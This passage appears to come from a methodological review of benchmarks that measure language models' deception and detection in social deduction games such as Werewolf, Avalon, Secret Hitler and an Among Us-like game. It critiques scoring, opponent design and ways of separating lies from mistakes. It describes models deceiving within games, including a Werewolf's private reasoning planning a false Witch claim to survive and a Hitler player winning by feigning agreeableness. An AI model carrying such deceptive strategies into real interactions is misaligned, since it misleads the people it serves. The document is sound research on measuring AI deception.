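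Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried to directly rank the 28 possible pairs of eight models. One pair beats another if both its members win a game that both members of the other pair lose, whatever roles they play.

The results were too close to identify a best pair. Many pairs were only a few Elo points apart, and the top three tied in the number of other pairs they beat. Another ranking method could only sort the 28 pairs into six broad groups.

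The researchers suggest that missing comparisons may be part of the reason. In their table of comparisons, 368 of the 756 entries were empty, a share they give as 48%. But 336 of the 368 had to be empty. Two pairs with a model in common cannot be compared, because that model would have to both win and lose.

Only 32 of the other 420 entries (about 8%) were empty, so missing data seems less important than the 48% figure suggests. A more likely explanation is that the differences between pairs were small compared with the noise. The method also combines all roles, so two Werewolves who planned an attack together count the same as two Villagers who barely interacted.

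A study of how well particular models cooperate would do better to schedule pairs of them deliberately, keep their roles fixed, and use the same opponents for each pair. This would require fewer combinations and make it easier to tell whether two models work well together or are just good players individually.

### Scripted opponents in Avalon

Fixed opponents let researchers compare models that never play each other and test a new model without replaying every earlier match. But a model may score well only because it exploits a weakness in those opponents.

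In their main experiment, Light and colleagues placed one language model at a five-player Avalon table with four scripted bots. The bots track who could be evil based on the number of fail votes on each mission. They ignore conversation and how players vote on proposed teams.

GPT-3.5 won 22.2% of its games as an ordinary good player, while a bot in the same seat won 38.2%. As the Assassin, GPT-3.5 won 66.7% and the bot won 61.8%. These comparisons seem to measure one player's contribution directly, because the other four players use the same strategy each time.

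However, the bot results come from 1,000 games, while the GPT-3.5 results reportedly come from 30. No whole number of wins in 30 games gives 22.2%, so the number of games for that seat may have been different. With about 30 games, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 11% to 40%. That range includes the bot's 38.2%, so the result isn't strong evidence that GPT-3.5 was worse.

Another problem is that the bots can't write messages, so the model being tested writes theirs too. When Light and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as the Assassin, it had to identify Merlin from a conversation in which GPT-3.5 had written every player's messages. It named Merlin correctly in 67% of its attempts with discussion and 8% without it.

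Light and colleagues suspect that the bots' messages gave the roles away. If so, a model that writes revealing messages as Merlin makes its own job as the Assassin easier. Using the same separate model to write the messages in every test would remove this advantage.

Even that change would not make the benchmark a good test of lying. The bots ignore what other players tell them, so neither lies nor honest arguments can change their decisions. A model can still benefit from understanding the conversation.

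### Reputation-based opponents in Secret Hitler

Bauer (2025), in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, used a similar design for Secret Hitler, in which three liberals face a fascist and a player with the secret role of Hitler. Each round, the players elect a president and chancellor, who secretly choose a policy from a random draw. The fascists can win by passing enough fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have passed.

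One language model played with four bots in at least 100 games. Each bot keeps a reputation score for every other player, updates it according to that player's actions, and is more likely to cooperate with players with high scores. A language model writes the bots' messages.

All five models won at least 79% of their games as Hitler. R1 Distill 70B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, won 97%, compared with 54.5% for human players. But the humans were playing against other humans, and Bauer warns that the rates are not directly comparable. If roles were assigned at random, a model would play Hitler in only about 20 of 100 games.

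According to Bauer, Hitler does well by acting like an agreeable liberal, which comes naturally to language models. The opponents probably make this strategy more effective. Bauer says the bots base their trust on actions such as passing policies, so a model can gain that trust without saying anything convincing. The 97% result is evidence that R1 Distill 70B can beat these bots as Hitler, but not good evidence that it would deceive people better than a human would.

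Bauer also tried to measure a player's contribution without relying on who won, using a formula that scores the state of the game from −1 (good for the fascists) to 1 (good for the liberals). When the tested model is in government, Bauer credits it with the change in the score during that round.

This gives more information than a single win or loss. Bauer intended it to remove the influence of teammates, but it only partly does so because the other member of the government also helps choose the policy. Both members also depend on which policies they happen to draw.

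The score can also penalize good deception. Four of the five models had a negative average effect as Hitler, even though they won 79% to 86% of their games in that role. A likely reason is that the score credits each action separately. Passing a liberal policy immediately makes the fascists' position look worse, but it may earn the trust that later gets Hitler elected.

### Random, reference and human opponents

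Random players are the simplest fixed opponents. In two-sided games, He et al. filled the entire opposing team with them. In free-for-all games, they replaced only one player, because replacing all the others would have removed the negotiation they wanted to test. In hidden-role games, the median model rated 205 Elo points above random play, equivalent to winning about 76% of the time. Beating random opponents is a useful check that a model can play the game, but it doesn't require successful deception.

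A reference language model is a more realistic opponent because it can respond to arguments. He et al. list earlier benchmarks that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the reference opponent. Such a comparison works only while the same version of the reference model remains available. It also stops distinguishing between new models if most of them beat the reference model almost every time.

Human opponents are the most relevant for claims about deceiving people, but testing with them is slower and more expensive. They also differ in skill and may learn from one game to the next. Bauer's program lets a person play, but the experiments included no live games between people and models.

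Bauer placed models in late rounds from recorded human games and compared their decisions with those of the original players. This gives every model the same situations without needing new human participants. When the proposed government had the same roles as in the original game, Llama 3.3 70B voted the same way as the human 62% of the time, compared with 85% for a simple rule-based bot and 54% for random voting.

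A decision that matches a human's isn't necessarily good, though. The bot's liberal players always vote yes, so its high score may partly reflect how often the people approved governments in these rounds. The replays also don't test whether a model could persuade those people to change their votes.

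## Handling invalid moves and misunderstood rules

A model can lose a hidden-role game without being outwitted, because some of its replies are unusable. A reply may be malformed, such as a vote missing its closing bracket, or readable but against the rules, such as a vote for a player who died the night before. The designers of the harness have to decide how to handle these replies, and their decision can change who wins.

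Malformed replies and illegal moves are evidence of different problems. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models play by calling tools, such as one that lists the legal moves. About 62% of their errors were replies with no usable action, and 38% were illegal moves. Most of the errors therefore reveal little about how well the models understand chess.

Misunderstood rules played a larger part in *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), which tested two small models on a new strategy game. When the models answered in free text, about 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal, and they won no games. The prompt included a rule against training in an occupied city, but attempts to do so made up 75% of one model's invalid moves and 43% of the other's.

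A model's invalid-move rate also applies only to the harness in which it was measured, because the same model can fail at very different rates in different setups. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on xiangqi (Chinese chess) and counted the games that each lost through an invalid or missing move. Mistral Large 3 lost 1% of its games this way in the "Sighted" setting and 94% when the benchmark restricted what the model could observe. Under the same restriction, Qwen 3.7 Max's rate fell from 25.5% to 3.4%.

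### What a harness can do with an unusable reply

There are five common policies, and most harnesses combine several of them.

| Policy | Example | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Offer only legal actions | Clocktower Radio | Models that don't know the rules or have lost track of the game |
| Allow retries | Game Arena | Models that make occasional slips |
| Forfeit the turn | SocialGym; Game Arena's Werewolf | Error-prone models, when a single turn matters little |
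| Count a loss | Game Arena's chess | Reliable models, especially against unreliable opponents |
| Discard the game | Clocktower Radio | Error-prone models, because their failures leave the record |

Clocktower Radio gives each player only the actions that are valid at that moment, so a player can't try to vote before someone has made a nomination. This prevents many illegal moves, but it can also help the player keep track of the game. A list of valid targets, for example, could remind a model who is still alive.

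Even so, a weak player given a list of legal moves still plays badly. When *Legal Is Not Good* restricted its two small models to legal moves, both lost every game to a simple rule-based player. Against a player that moved at random, one won 5 of 50 games and the other won 1. From the free-text results alone, the models could have seemed like decent players with a formatting problem, but the restricted games ruled that out.

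Retries help most when a model's errors are random slips. Suppose 5.9% of a model's first attempts fail and the harness allows three retries. If the attempts are independent, all four fail about once in 80,000 turns. But if each retry has a 90% chance of failing, the model still loses 4.3% of its turns.

Some small models get stuck repeating failed moves. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on Connect Four, and 96% of its failed moves exactly repeated an earlier failed move. Banning failed moves cut the repeats to 12%, but the share of all moves that were illegal fell only from 32% to 28%. The exact figures are uncertain because the published percentages are consistent with as few as eight games per setting.

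The wording of a retry message also matters, because explaining the error can teach the model something about the game. Game Arena's chess harness reports only that the move was illegal. Since March 26, 2026, Clocktower Radio has sent no error message when a model tries to nominate a player who has already been nominated that day. It converts the attempt to a "wait" action instead, partly because feedback might influence the game.

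The effect of a forfeited turn in Game Arena's Werewolf depends on the situation. Suppose three villagers and two Werewolves remain, the villagers all vote to exile the same Werewolf, and both Werewolves vote for the same villager. The villagers win the vote three to two. If one villager's vote is unreadable, the vote is tied and nobody is exiled. The Werewolves can then kill a villager that night and win at parity. If a Werewolf's vote is unreadable instead, the villagers win the vote three to one and the same Werewolf is still exiled.

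SocialGym (He et al.) doesn't retry malformed replies. It treats them as no action but leaves them visible to the other players. In team-against-team play, if one model often sends malformed replies and the other almost never does, the errors could reveal who is on which side. SocialGym doesn't report whether any model noticed this.

The harness treats technical failures differently, retrying any failed request to a model's provider and replaying the whole game. This is sensible because an outage isn't the model's mistake.

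Counting an invalid move as a loss is the harshest policy. Game Arena does this only in chess, after four failed attempts at a move. In poker, it turns a second illegal action in a row into a check or a fold. These rules affect some models far more than others. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that the best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per chess game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. They give no comparable figures for Werewolf.

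Counting invalid or missing moves as losses can also hurt strong players. Qwen 3.7 Max won more xiangqi games than most models in the "Sighted" setting, even though it lost a quarter of its games this way.

In a team game, the penalty for an invalid move also falls on the player's teammates, and the opponents get a win they may not have earned. This seems to have happened at a 2025 competition with 944 agents and four games, described in *MINDGAMES* (2026). In the six-player Mafia game, a small group of models made unusually many errors. The organizers concluded that the rankings could reflect how well an agent survived other players' errors as much as its strategy.

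Discarding the game avoids these unearned wins but hides the failures. Since March 25, 2026, Clocktower Radio has voided any game in which an error persists after retries. The site tracks errors in each game, but its leaderboard shows only ratings, win rates, cost and verbosity, so a model whose errors void one game in five could look as good as one that never voids any.

### How often replies fail in SocialGym

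He and colleagues audited these failures in unusual detail. Their 4,588 rated games took 155,971 model calls, or about 34 per game. The harness could not use 5.1% of the replies, about 8,000, as written. That share ranged from 0.6% for GPT-5-mini to 11.1% for Qwen3-1.7B.

Most of the failures came from Bohnanza, a card-trading game without hidden roles. Without it, the range was 0.05% to 5.9%. This range is more relevant to social deduction, but only six of the 21 games it covers have hidden roles.

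A rate of 5.9% sounds small, but a player has to reply many times in a game. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten calls is

1 − (1 − 0.059)^10 = 0.46, or 46%.

A model that fails on 0.05% of calls, the low end of the range, would have a failure in 0.5% of its ten-call games. A model at the high end would have a failure in almost half of them.

Errors are probably not independent. If a model fails repeatedly in the same situation, its errors cluster in fewer games, but those games are worse affected. The 46% figure is therefore probably too high for models that get stuck.

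A model can also fail on a turn and still win the game. If a single missed turn lowers a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, having one in 46% of games lowers the model's win rate by about 5 points. If a missed turn usually decides the game, the drop is much larger. The audit doesn't measure this effect, so it can't show how much of any difference between two models comes from unusable replies. This matters when comparing models by size, because the smallest models had these failures most often in the study by He and colleagues.

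### Legal moves that miss the point

An audit of unusable replies misses players who follow the rules but don't seem to understand the game. In Chameleon, the Citizens' clues should hint at the secret word without revealing it to the Chameleon. Qwen3-1.7B's Citizens gave the word itself as a clue in every game. In one game, the category was "weather event" and all four Citizens gave the secret word, "sleet". These replies were valid, so the harness would not have rejected them.

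Four other models also stated the word as a clue in some games. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o leaked it only later, in the discussion. GPT-5-mini's Citizens once gave "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout" as clues, and then one of them explained that all four pointed to rugby.

Resistance is another likely example. When Qwen2.5-3B played on the majority side, it approved only 7% of proposed teams without a Spy and 22% of those with one. Under the published rules of The Resistance, the Spies win if players reject five teams in a row. Qwen2.5-3B's majority side may therefore have lost many games by voting no. This would help explain why it had the lowest majority rating of the ten models, and it would mean that its opponents won as Spies without having to deceive anyone.

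A Werewolf's vote against its own partner is harder to interpret, because Werewolves sometimes sacrifice a partner to gain trust. Qwen3-1.7B cast 36% of its day votes as a Werewolf against its partner, when a random vote would hit the partner 20% to 25% of the time. But GPT-5-mini never voted this way, and a model that does so more often than chance may not have understood who its allies were.

As a villager, Qwen3-1.7B voted for a Werewolf only 16% of the time, well below the 43% expected from random votes. It may have misunderstood the task. He et al. also count votes for dead players as wrong, which would lower the rate. But the Werewolves may have talked it into voting for innocent players, which is what a deception benchmark is meant to measure.

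Misunderstanding the game can even improve a model's results. Qwen3-1.7B ranked last overall in SocialGym but first in Insider, a word-guessing game in which everyone loses if nobody finds the word. Its Citizens asked poor questions, only 16% of which got a "yes", compared with 39% to 71% for the other models. The Insider therefore had to step in, which exposed it. In 80% of the games in which the group found the word, the Insider was the only player to guess correctly.

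Larger models sometimes misjudge the goal too. In SocialGym's Bargaining game, two players repeatedly split ten tokens, and the player with more tokens at the end wins. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games. GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. Accepting less than half makes sense if the goal is to collect tokens, but in this game it gives the opponent a larger gain.

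### Whether these failures count as social skill

There is a good case for counting the Chameleon failures. Keeping a secret requires knowing who else can hear, and a model that forgets this might make the same mistake outside a game. He et al. found that how often models kept the word out of their clues had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on FANToM, which tests whether a model can track what the people in a conversation know, and 0.76 with scores on PrivacyLens, a privacy test. This measure and a similar one from Spyfall had correlations of only 0.34 to 0.51 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that the leaks reflect more than a general lack of ability, although ten models are too few to be confident about the difference.

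But the prompt may be part of the problem. SocialGym's rules list the Chameleon among the players in the discussion, and its messages appear in the transcript, but the prompt doesn't warn the Citizens that the Chameleon reads their messages. A human would probably assume this. If adding a sentence with that warning stopped the leaks, they would be better described as a failure to infer an unstated rule than as an inability to keep a secret. He et al. didn't run this test.

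Before each Citizen gives its clue, a harness could also privately ask it whether the Chameleon will see the clue. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) used questions of this kind in a game about booking travel. One player answered a travel agent's questions, and between turns the program privately asked that player what the agent already knew. When GPT-4 and Claude made mistakes, they mostly treated information they had already shared as still private. A Citizen that wrongly believes its clue is private would have no reason to hide the word.

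If the Citizen, when asked, says that the Chameleon can't see the clue, it has misunderstood the rules. If it answers correctly but reveals the word anyway, it has failed at planning or self-control. Asking the question might remind the model to be careful, so games that include it should be separate from the games that determine the ratings.

The opposite conclusion applies to Insider, because Qwen3-1.7B's first place there is weak evidence of its detection skill. A fairer measure would use only games in which several players had guessed the word. That would leave Qwen3-1.7B with at most five of its 27 games on the majority side.

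Screening out the Chameleon failures would be even less practical, because Qwen3-1.7B's Citizens stated the word in every game, so the model would have no games left. Keeping the games and publishing the failure rate beside the win rate is better. Readers can then see that a Chameleon who beat Qwen3-1.7B didn't need to bluff well.

### Scoring all games or only clean ones

Unusable replies are easier to screen out than misunderstandings, because the harness can record each one. An analyst could drop every game with an invalid move and compare the models on the rest. The remaining games are not a random sample, however, so this comparison may not isolate skill from formatting.

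Errors are more common in some situations than in others. In Game Arena's chess, models that often needed retries needed only about 10% to 20% of them in the first half of the game, before positions became complicated. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) found a similar pattern in the board game Ludo, where Qwen-2.5-7B made illegal moves about 40% of the time overall but none in three types of position where it only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving an existing one. Dropping games with errors is therefore likely to leave shorter, easier games.

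A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of a model's games as the village are short and half are long. Without invalid moves, it would win 70% of the short games and 30% of the long ones, or 50% overall. It makes an invalid move in 20% of the short games and 60% of the long ones.

- If the harness corrected every invalid move at no cost to the model, it would win 50%.
- If the analyst drops every game with an invalid move, two thirds of the remaining games are short, and its win rate is 57%.
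- If every invalid move counts as a loss, its win rate is 34%.

The model's skill is the same in all three cases. Dropping games with errors can also bias the win rate downward. If the two win rates were swapped, so that the model did better in long games than in short ones, its win rate would fall to 43% after those games were dropped.

Removing games can also unbalance a schedule. An analyst who drops one game in mirrored play should also drop or replay its partner. Otherwise, one model may have more games on the stronger side.

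#### The precedent of clembench

Clembench came out before hidden-role benchmarks became common. It is a set of conversational games, most of them cooperative, in which a program checks every reply. If a player still hasn't made a valid move after several prompts, the program aborts the game. Chalamalasetti and colleagues report the percentage of games a model completes and, separately, the quality of its play in those games. They multiply the averages of these two measures and divide by 100 to get an overall "clemscore".

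The table shows the same calculation for two of the games. In Taboo, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it. In the drawing game, one player describes a grid of characters for the other to reproduce.

| Game | Model | Completed | Quality of completed games | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Vicuna-13B | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Taboo | GPT-4 | 95% | 76 | 72 |
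| Drawing | GPT-3.5 | 97.5% | 60 | 59 |
| Drawing | GPT-4 | 77.5% | 89 | 69 |

Vicuna-13B completed only 5% of its Taboo games, probably 3 out of 59, and those may have had the easiest words. Judged on completed games alone, it had a perfect score and beat GPT-4. In the drawing game, GPT-3.5 followed the format better but GPT-4 did the task better, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

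Later work still uses this split. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3.5-2B completed 29% of its games with an average quality of 42, for a clemscore of 12. Completing every game at the same quality would raise the score to 42, while playing perfectly in only the games it completed would raise it to 29. Failure to finish therefore lowered the score more than poor play did, assuming the unfinished games were no harder than the others.

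Quality scores alone can also mislead in comparisons with people. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) reports average quality scores of 86.9 for people and 82.2 for the best model, o3-mini, on the same games. The people completed all of their games, so the comparison is fair to them only if o3-mini also completed nearly all of its games.

Clembench's method doesn't transfer directly to Werewolf. When a cooperative game ends early, both players can get zero. In Werewolf, giving both teams zero would punish the team that didn't cause the failure, while giving that team a win would credit it with skill it may not have shown. The harness therefore has to record which player failed. The MINDGAMES organizers did this and also released a fixed pool of opponents that rarely cause errors, so that a new agent's results depend less on other players' mistakes.

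#### What to report

The main result should include every game under a failure policy that the researchers fixed in advance, to measure how well the models play in that harness. A second result should include only games in which neither side made an invalid move. If a difference between two models appears in both results, invalid moves are less likely to explain it. If it appears in only one, it is weak evidence that one model is better at deception or detection. The true difference in skill can still lie outside the range between the two results, because each has its own bias.

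Benchmarks should report invalid-move rates alongside both results, broken down by model and side. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategy games, reports the share of each model's moves that the harness replaced with a fallback and the share of matches with at least one such replacement. The share of matches is more useful for judging win rates, because ten failures in one game are less of a problem than one failure in each of ten games. Benchmarks that discard games should also report how many they discarded and which model caused each failure.

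If the budget allows, replaying some of the same deals under a more forgiving policy is better than filtering because it keeps the difficult games in the sample. For example, researchers could offer only legal moves and see how much each model improves. *Legal Is Not Good* made this kind of comparison and showed that the two small models' problems went far beyond invalid moves.

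## Telling lies from mistaken beliefs about the game

A harness can flag an invalid move automatically, but a false statement is harder to interpret. In games where GPT-5.5 played every role, a crew member claimed to have seen Diana alive when she was already dead, and an impostor made the same kind of claim about Eve, who was also dead. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song et al., 2026) counts the first statement as a hallucination and the second as deception because of the speakers' roles.

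The impostor may well have been lying, since the sighting supported its alibi. But it ran on the same model as the crew member and could have made the same mistake. A benchmark that counts every false statement by the minority side as a lie therefore credits models with deception for some of their mistakes.

A false statement can arise in at least five ways:

| Case | Example from Werewolf |
|---|---|
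| Deliberate lie | A Werewolf claims to be the Seer |
| Hallucinated event | A villager quotes an accusation that nobody made |
| Faulty memory | A villager remembers Ben's vote against Ana as a vote against Carl |
| Reasonable but wrong inference | A villager concludes that Ben is a Werewolf because he defended one |
| Repeated testimony | A villager passes on a fake Seer's claim that Ben is a Werewolf |

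The same sentence can belong in several rows. One villager may say "Ben is a Werewolf" because they inferred it, and another may be repeating what someone else said. If Ben is innocent, a Werewolf who says this is lying, because Werewolves know who their partners are.

### Sorting false statements

The following procedure separates most of these cases:

1. Split the statement into separate claims. Set aside any that nobody could check, such as "Ben seems nervous".
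2. Compare each claim with the game log. If the claim is true, stop, although a true claim can still mislead.
3. Compare a false claim with everything the harness had shown that player by then. This establishes whether the player had the correct information, or no information at all.
4. Search the earlier discussion for the same claim. If another player made it first, and the speaker had no reason to know better, it is probably repeated testimony.
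5. Read the speaker's private reasoning, if the harness recorded it. If the reasoning contains the truth and the public statement contradicts it, the statement is a deliberate lie. If the reasoning contains the same error, the speaker was probably mistaken. The log then shows whether the speaker garbled a real event, invented one or drew a wrong conclusion from real evidence.
6. If the reasoning doesn't mention the claim, record the case as unresolved.

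The third step requires a record of who could see what. In the *Verbal Werewolf* (2025) harness, for example, every role can see past votes and discussions, but only the Seer can see the Seer's findings and only the Werewolves can see their earlier choices of victim.

Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, labeled 2,360 statements by human Werewolf players according to what each speaker knew at the time. A statement is labeled true if the speaker's private knowledge implies it, false if that knowledge implies the opposite, and neutral otherwise, which includes guesses and questions. In the version these people played, a player's role can change overnight without the player knowing, so an honest statement about one's own role can contradict the game log and still be labeled true.

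The definition assumes that players remember everything they have seen. A villager who misstates yesterday's vote because they forgot it gets the same "false" label as a Werewolf who lies about it, so the label can't replace the fifth step.

One of Foaster's games shows how the steps work together. A Werewolf called Hugo, played by Kimi K2, publicly asked why the Werewolves had targeted Alice. They had, so his premise would count as true when checked against the log. But the game master had not announced the target, and only the Werewolves and the Witch could have known it.

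When Alice pointed this out, Hugo claimed to be the Witch. In its private reasoning, Hugo described the claim as its only way to survive and predicted that the real Witch might stay silent, so the claim was clearly a lie. Hugo's earlier statement was true, but making it was a mistake because it gave the Werewolf away.

### The limits of written reasoning

Private reasoning is rarely this explicit. A model can make a false claim without discussing it beforehand, so the lack of such discussion is not evidence that the model believed the claim. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

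Reasoning that supports the public story is ambiguous too. A model playing a Werewolf may stay in character in its private notes, or write down an alibi it plans to use. Asking for such notes can also change how the model plays.

One check is to remove the incentive to lie and see whether the model then gives the true answer. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one of its tests of belief. In Werewolf, a researcher could stop the game, give a fresh copy of the model the same history and ask a neutral question about what happened. If the copy answers correctly almost every time, the original false statement was probably not a memory error. If the copy often makes the same mistake, there is little basis for calling the statement a lie.

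### How QUACK checks players' claims

QUACK's game resembles Among Us. Five Geese (the crew) and one Duck (the impostor) move around a ten-room map. The Geese win by completing their tasks, voting out the Duck or surviving until time runs out. The Duck wins if it kills enough Geese to leave only one.

Players see images of the map and their current room, along with a text summary. They also receive a running record of where they have been, whom they have met and what happened in earlier meetings. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players speak in turn and then vote.

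Yuan and colleagues measure play at three levels:

- **Game outcomes**, such as who won and how often the group ejected the Duck rather than a Goose.
- **Behavior**, such as how accurately the Geese voted, how efficiently they did their tasks and how far the Duck moved after a kill.
- **Statements**, meaning whether what players said in meetings matches what happened.

For the third level, GPT-5.5 splits each message into claims of five kinds: where a player was, whom the speaker saw, what a player was doing, accusations, and defenses of other players. A program that doesn't use a language model then checks each claim against a step-by-step record of the game and marks it as true, false, right except for the room, nearly true, or impossible to check. Claims that it can't check don't affect the error rates.

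Human reviewers agreed with both the extraction and the verdict for 199 of 200 claims. In a separate sample of 20 messages, the extractor found 220 of the 223 claims a person had listed.

The experiment used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In three settings, one model played every role. In the other six, one model played the Geese and another played the Duck. Each setting had 30 games, for a total of 270, and all settings used the same random seeds. Each model therefore played the Geese in 90 games.

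### Winning with false beliefs

GPT-5.5 had the highest win rate on the majority side, but about one in six of its checkable claims about locations and sightings was false.

| Model playing the Geese | Win rate | Hallucinated location and sighting claims | Unsupported accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 12.2% |

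These results are good evidence that a team can win while many of its members' statements are wrong, but weaker evidence about why those statements are wrong. Yuan and colleagues call a Goose's false location claim a hallucination, although the Goose might instead be repeating the Duck's false alibi. Their checks don't distinguish this from an invented event or a faulty memory.

QUACK also defines "unsupported" narrowly. An accusation counts as supported if the accuser had some first-hand basis or if another player had already named the accused in that meeting. But calling the meeting counts as a first-hand basis, so some accusations with very little evidence count as supported. One Goose had seen nobody but suspected Bob because of his route and timing. QUACK counts this as unsupported, though it may have been a reasonable inference from what others had said.

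The hallucination rate also depends on which model extracts the claims. When Yuan and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the extractor, the rate in the same 30 GPT-5.5 games rose from 12.4% to 21.4%. This 9-point increase is larger than the gap between any two models in the table. The rate of unsupported accusations changed less, falling from 10.9% to 9.5%.

Claude also extracted 19% more claims per game. Since the human check found that GPT-5.5 missed only about 1%, the two extractors probably differ in what they count as a claim. A comparison between models should therefore use at least two extractors and check that the ranking stays the same.

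Another reason to doubt Claude Opus 4.7's apparent advantage is that the published rates are averages over games, and games with no checkable claims seem to count as zero. When Claude played every role, the Duck's claims averaged 38.8% true and 11.2% false, which adds up to exactly 50%. In the games between a GPT-5.5 crew and a Claude Duck, the two figures add up to 100%.

The simplest explanation is that the Duck made no checkable claims in half of the all-Claude games. If so, about 22% of its checkable claims were false in the other games, twice the published rate. The same averaging could lower Claude's measured hallucination rate as a Goose. Against a Gemini Duck, only 52.0% of the Claude crew's claims were true on average, though only 11.7% of its location and sighting claims were false.

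### Using honest players as a comparison

Players on the majority side usually have little reason to lie about what they saw, so their rate of false claims roughly estimates how often the same model makes honest mistakes.

Suppose a model makes 200 checkable claims as a Werewolf, of which 60 (30%) are false, and 200 as a villager, of which 30 (15%) are false. Counting all 60 of the Werewolf's false claims as lies would include its ordinary mistakes. Subtracting the villager's rate leaves 15%, or 30 lies.

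This subtraction is only approximate. A deliberate lie can't also be an honest mistake, so the 15% error rate should apply only to the claims that are not lies. If *f* is the share of the Werewolf's claims that are false, *m* is the error rate among its sincere claims and *L* is the share that are lies, then

f = L + m(1 − L), so L = (f − m)/(1 − m).

In the example, *L* is 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%, which is about 35 lies.

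A bigger problem is that werewolves and villagers may have different error rates. Werewolves know who their partners are, so they should make fewer wrong guesses about roles. If their error rate is 10%, the estimate rises to 44 lies. But they also have to keep track of a false story, and if this raises their error rate to 20%, the estimate falls to 25.

Werewolves and villagers also make different kinds of claims. An accused Werewolf may give a detailed alibi, while a villager may make a few simple claims about votes. Comparing claims of the same kind, from the same model and stage of the game, reduces this problem. Villagers sometimes lie too, for example by claiming to be the Seer to draw the Werewolves' attack away from the real Seer. Even a good estimate of the number of lies doesn't show which statements were lies.

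QUACK's results show why the comparison matters. In three settings, the Duck's true and false claims add up to at least 99%, so games without checkable claims have little or no effect on its rates:

| Geese | Duck | Geese's claims that were not true | Duck's claims that were not true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.1% | 25.2% |
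| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 15.5% | 23.8% |

The Duck's claims were false only 4 to 8 percentage points more often than the Geese's. Different models played the two sides, and 30 games per setting is too few to measure the gap precisely. Even so, counting every false claim by the Duck as deception would probably overstate the number of lies several times over.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the group ejected the Duck after 75.2% of meetings in which it made a verifiably false claim. They call this the lie detection rate, but the players may have voted against the Duck for other reasons. They don't report whether the group ejected the Duck less often after meetings in which it made no such claim, so the rate doesn't show that the false claims gave it away.

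### Asking players whether they lied

In WOLF, Agarwal and colleagues privately ask the speaker after each public statement whether it was deceptive and, if so, what kind of deception it used. The other players also judge the statement, but nobody compares it with the game log.

Self-reports could help identify intent, including when a speaker misleads others without saying anything false. But in WOLF they barely differ between the two sides. Villagers called 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%), compared with 56 of 74 for Werewolves (76%). Agarwal and colleagues attribute the Villagers' high rate to hedging and cautious omissions. If so, the label covers too much ordinary caution to be a good measure of lying.

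The published totals also conflict. The abstract reports that Werewolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns, not 76%. It also reports that the analysis covered 7,320 statements, but the table by role contains only 324.

The evidence that players can detect deception is similarly weak. Agarwal and colleagues report a precision of 71–73%, which is the share of statements flagged as deceptive that the speaker had also labeled deceptive. But in their detailed counts, speakers had labeled 72% of all judged statements deceptive, so a player that flagged every statement would have had a precision of 72%. Recalculating the players' precision from the same counts gives 77%, only slightly above that baseline.

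Mittal reuses WOLF's program and method in Triadic Werewolf and gets nearly the opposite pattern. Villagers called 0% to 7% of their own statements deceptive, depending on the model and setting, while werewolves called 91% to 100% of theirs deceptive. GPT-4.1's villagers reported no deception in 576 statements.

This looks more plausible, but the Werewolves' labels may partly reflect their role. The question reminds each speaker of its role, and the game instructions tell Werewolves to deceive. A Werewolf could therefore label a harmless true statement as deceptive because it helps the speaker blend in. Comparing these labels with the game log would show how many of the statements were false.

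This also affects Mittal's conclusion that Werewolves are better at hiding than they think. When the Jester used no lessons from earlier games, GPT-4.1's Werewolves called about 99% of their statements deceptive, and the other players flagged 82%. The 17-point gap could come from successful deception, or from statements that the speakers should not have labeled deceptive.

Comparisons of deception styles have the same weakness. When DeepSeek-V3.1 played the Jester, it classified about 62% of its statements as fabrications, while GPT-4.1 classified none of its own as fabrications. DeepSeek may have invented more facts, or the two models may use the label differently.

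In each game the speaker and the observers run on the same model, so agreement between them doesn't independently confirm that a statement was a lie. Mittal suggests treating GPT-4.1's and DeepSeek's most confident flags as ground truth because they match the speaker's own label at least 99% of the time, but this shows only that copies of a model agree about what to call deceptive.

### Labeling statements by role

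In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,404 public statements from 150 Chinese Werewolf games between 12 models. They used only the speaker's role and did not check whether any statement was true.

Their main comparison covers 1,394 statements by ordinary Werewolves and 1,791 by ordinary villagers. It leaves out special roles such as the Seer, because reporting an inspection requires different language from ordinary discussion. After adjusting for the model and statement length, they found that Werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty than villagers did.

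The word count was misleading because almost all of the extra emotional language it found among Werewolves came from *tai*, the Chinese word for "too". One Werewolf used it to call two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence", which is a comment on the evidence, not an expression of emotion. Without *tai*, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 dictionary matches per 100 words.

Human raters also found differences when they scored 392 statements without knowing the speakers' roles. Werewolves scored higher on emotional emphasis, defensive overexplaining, attempts to seem trustworthy and focus on themselves. Five language models guessed a speaker's side from a single statement correctly 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

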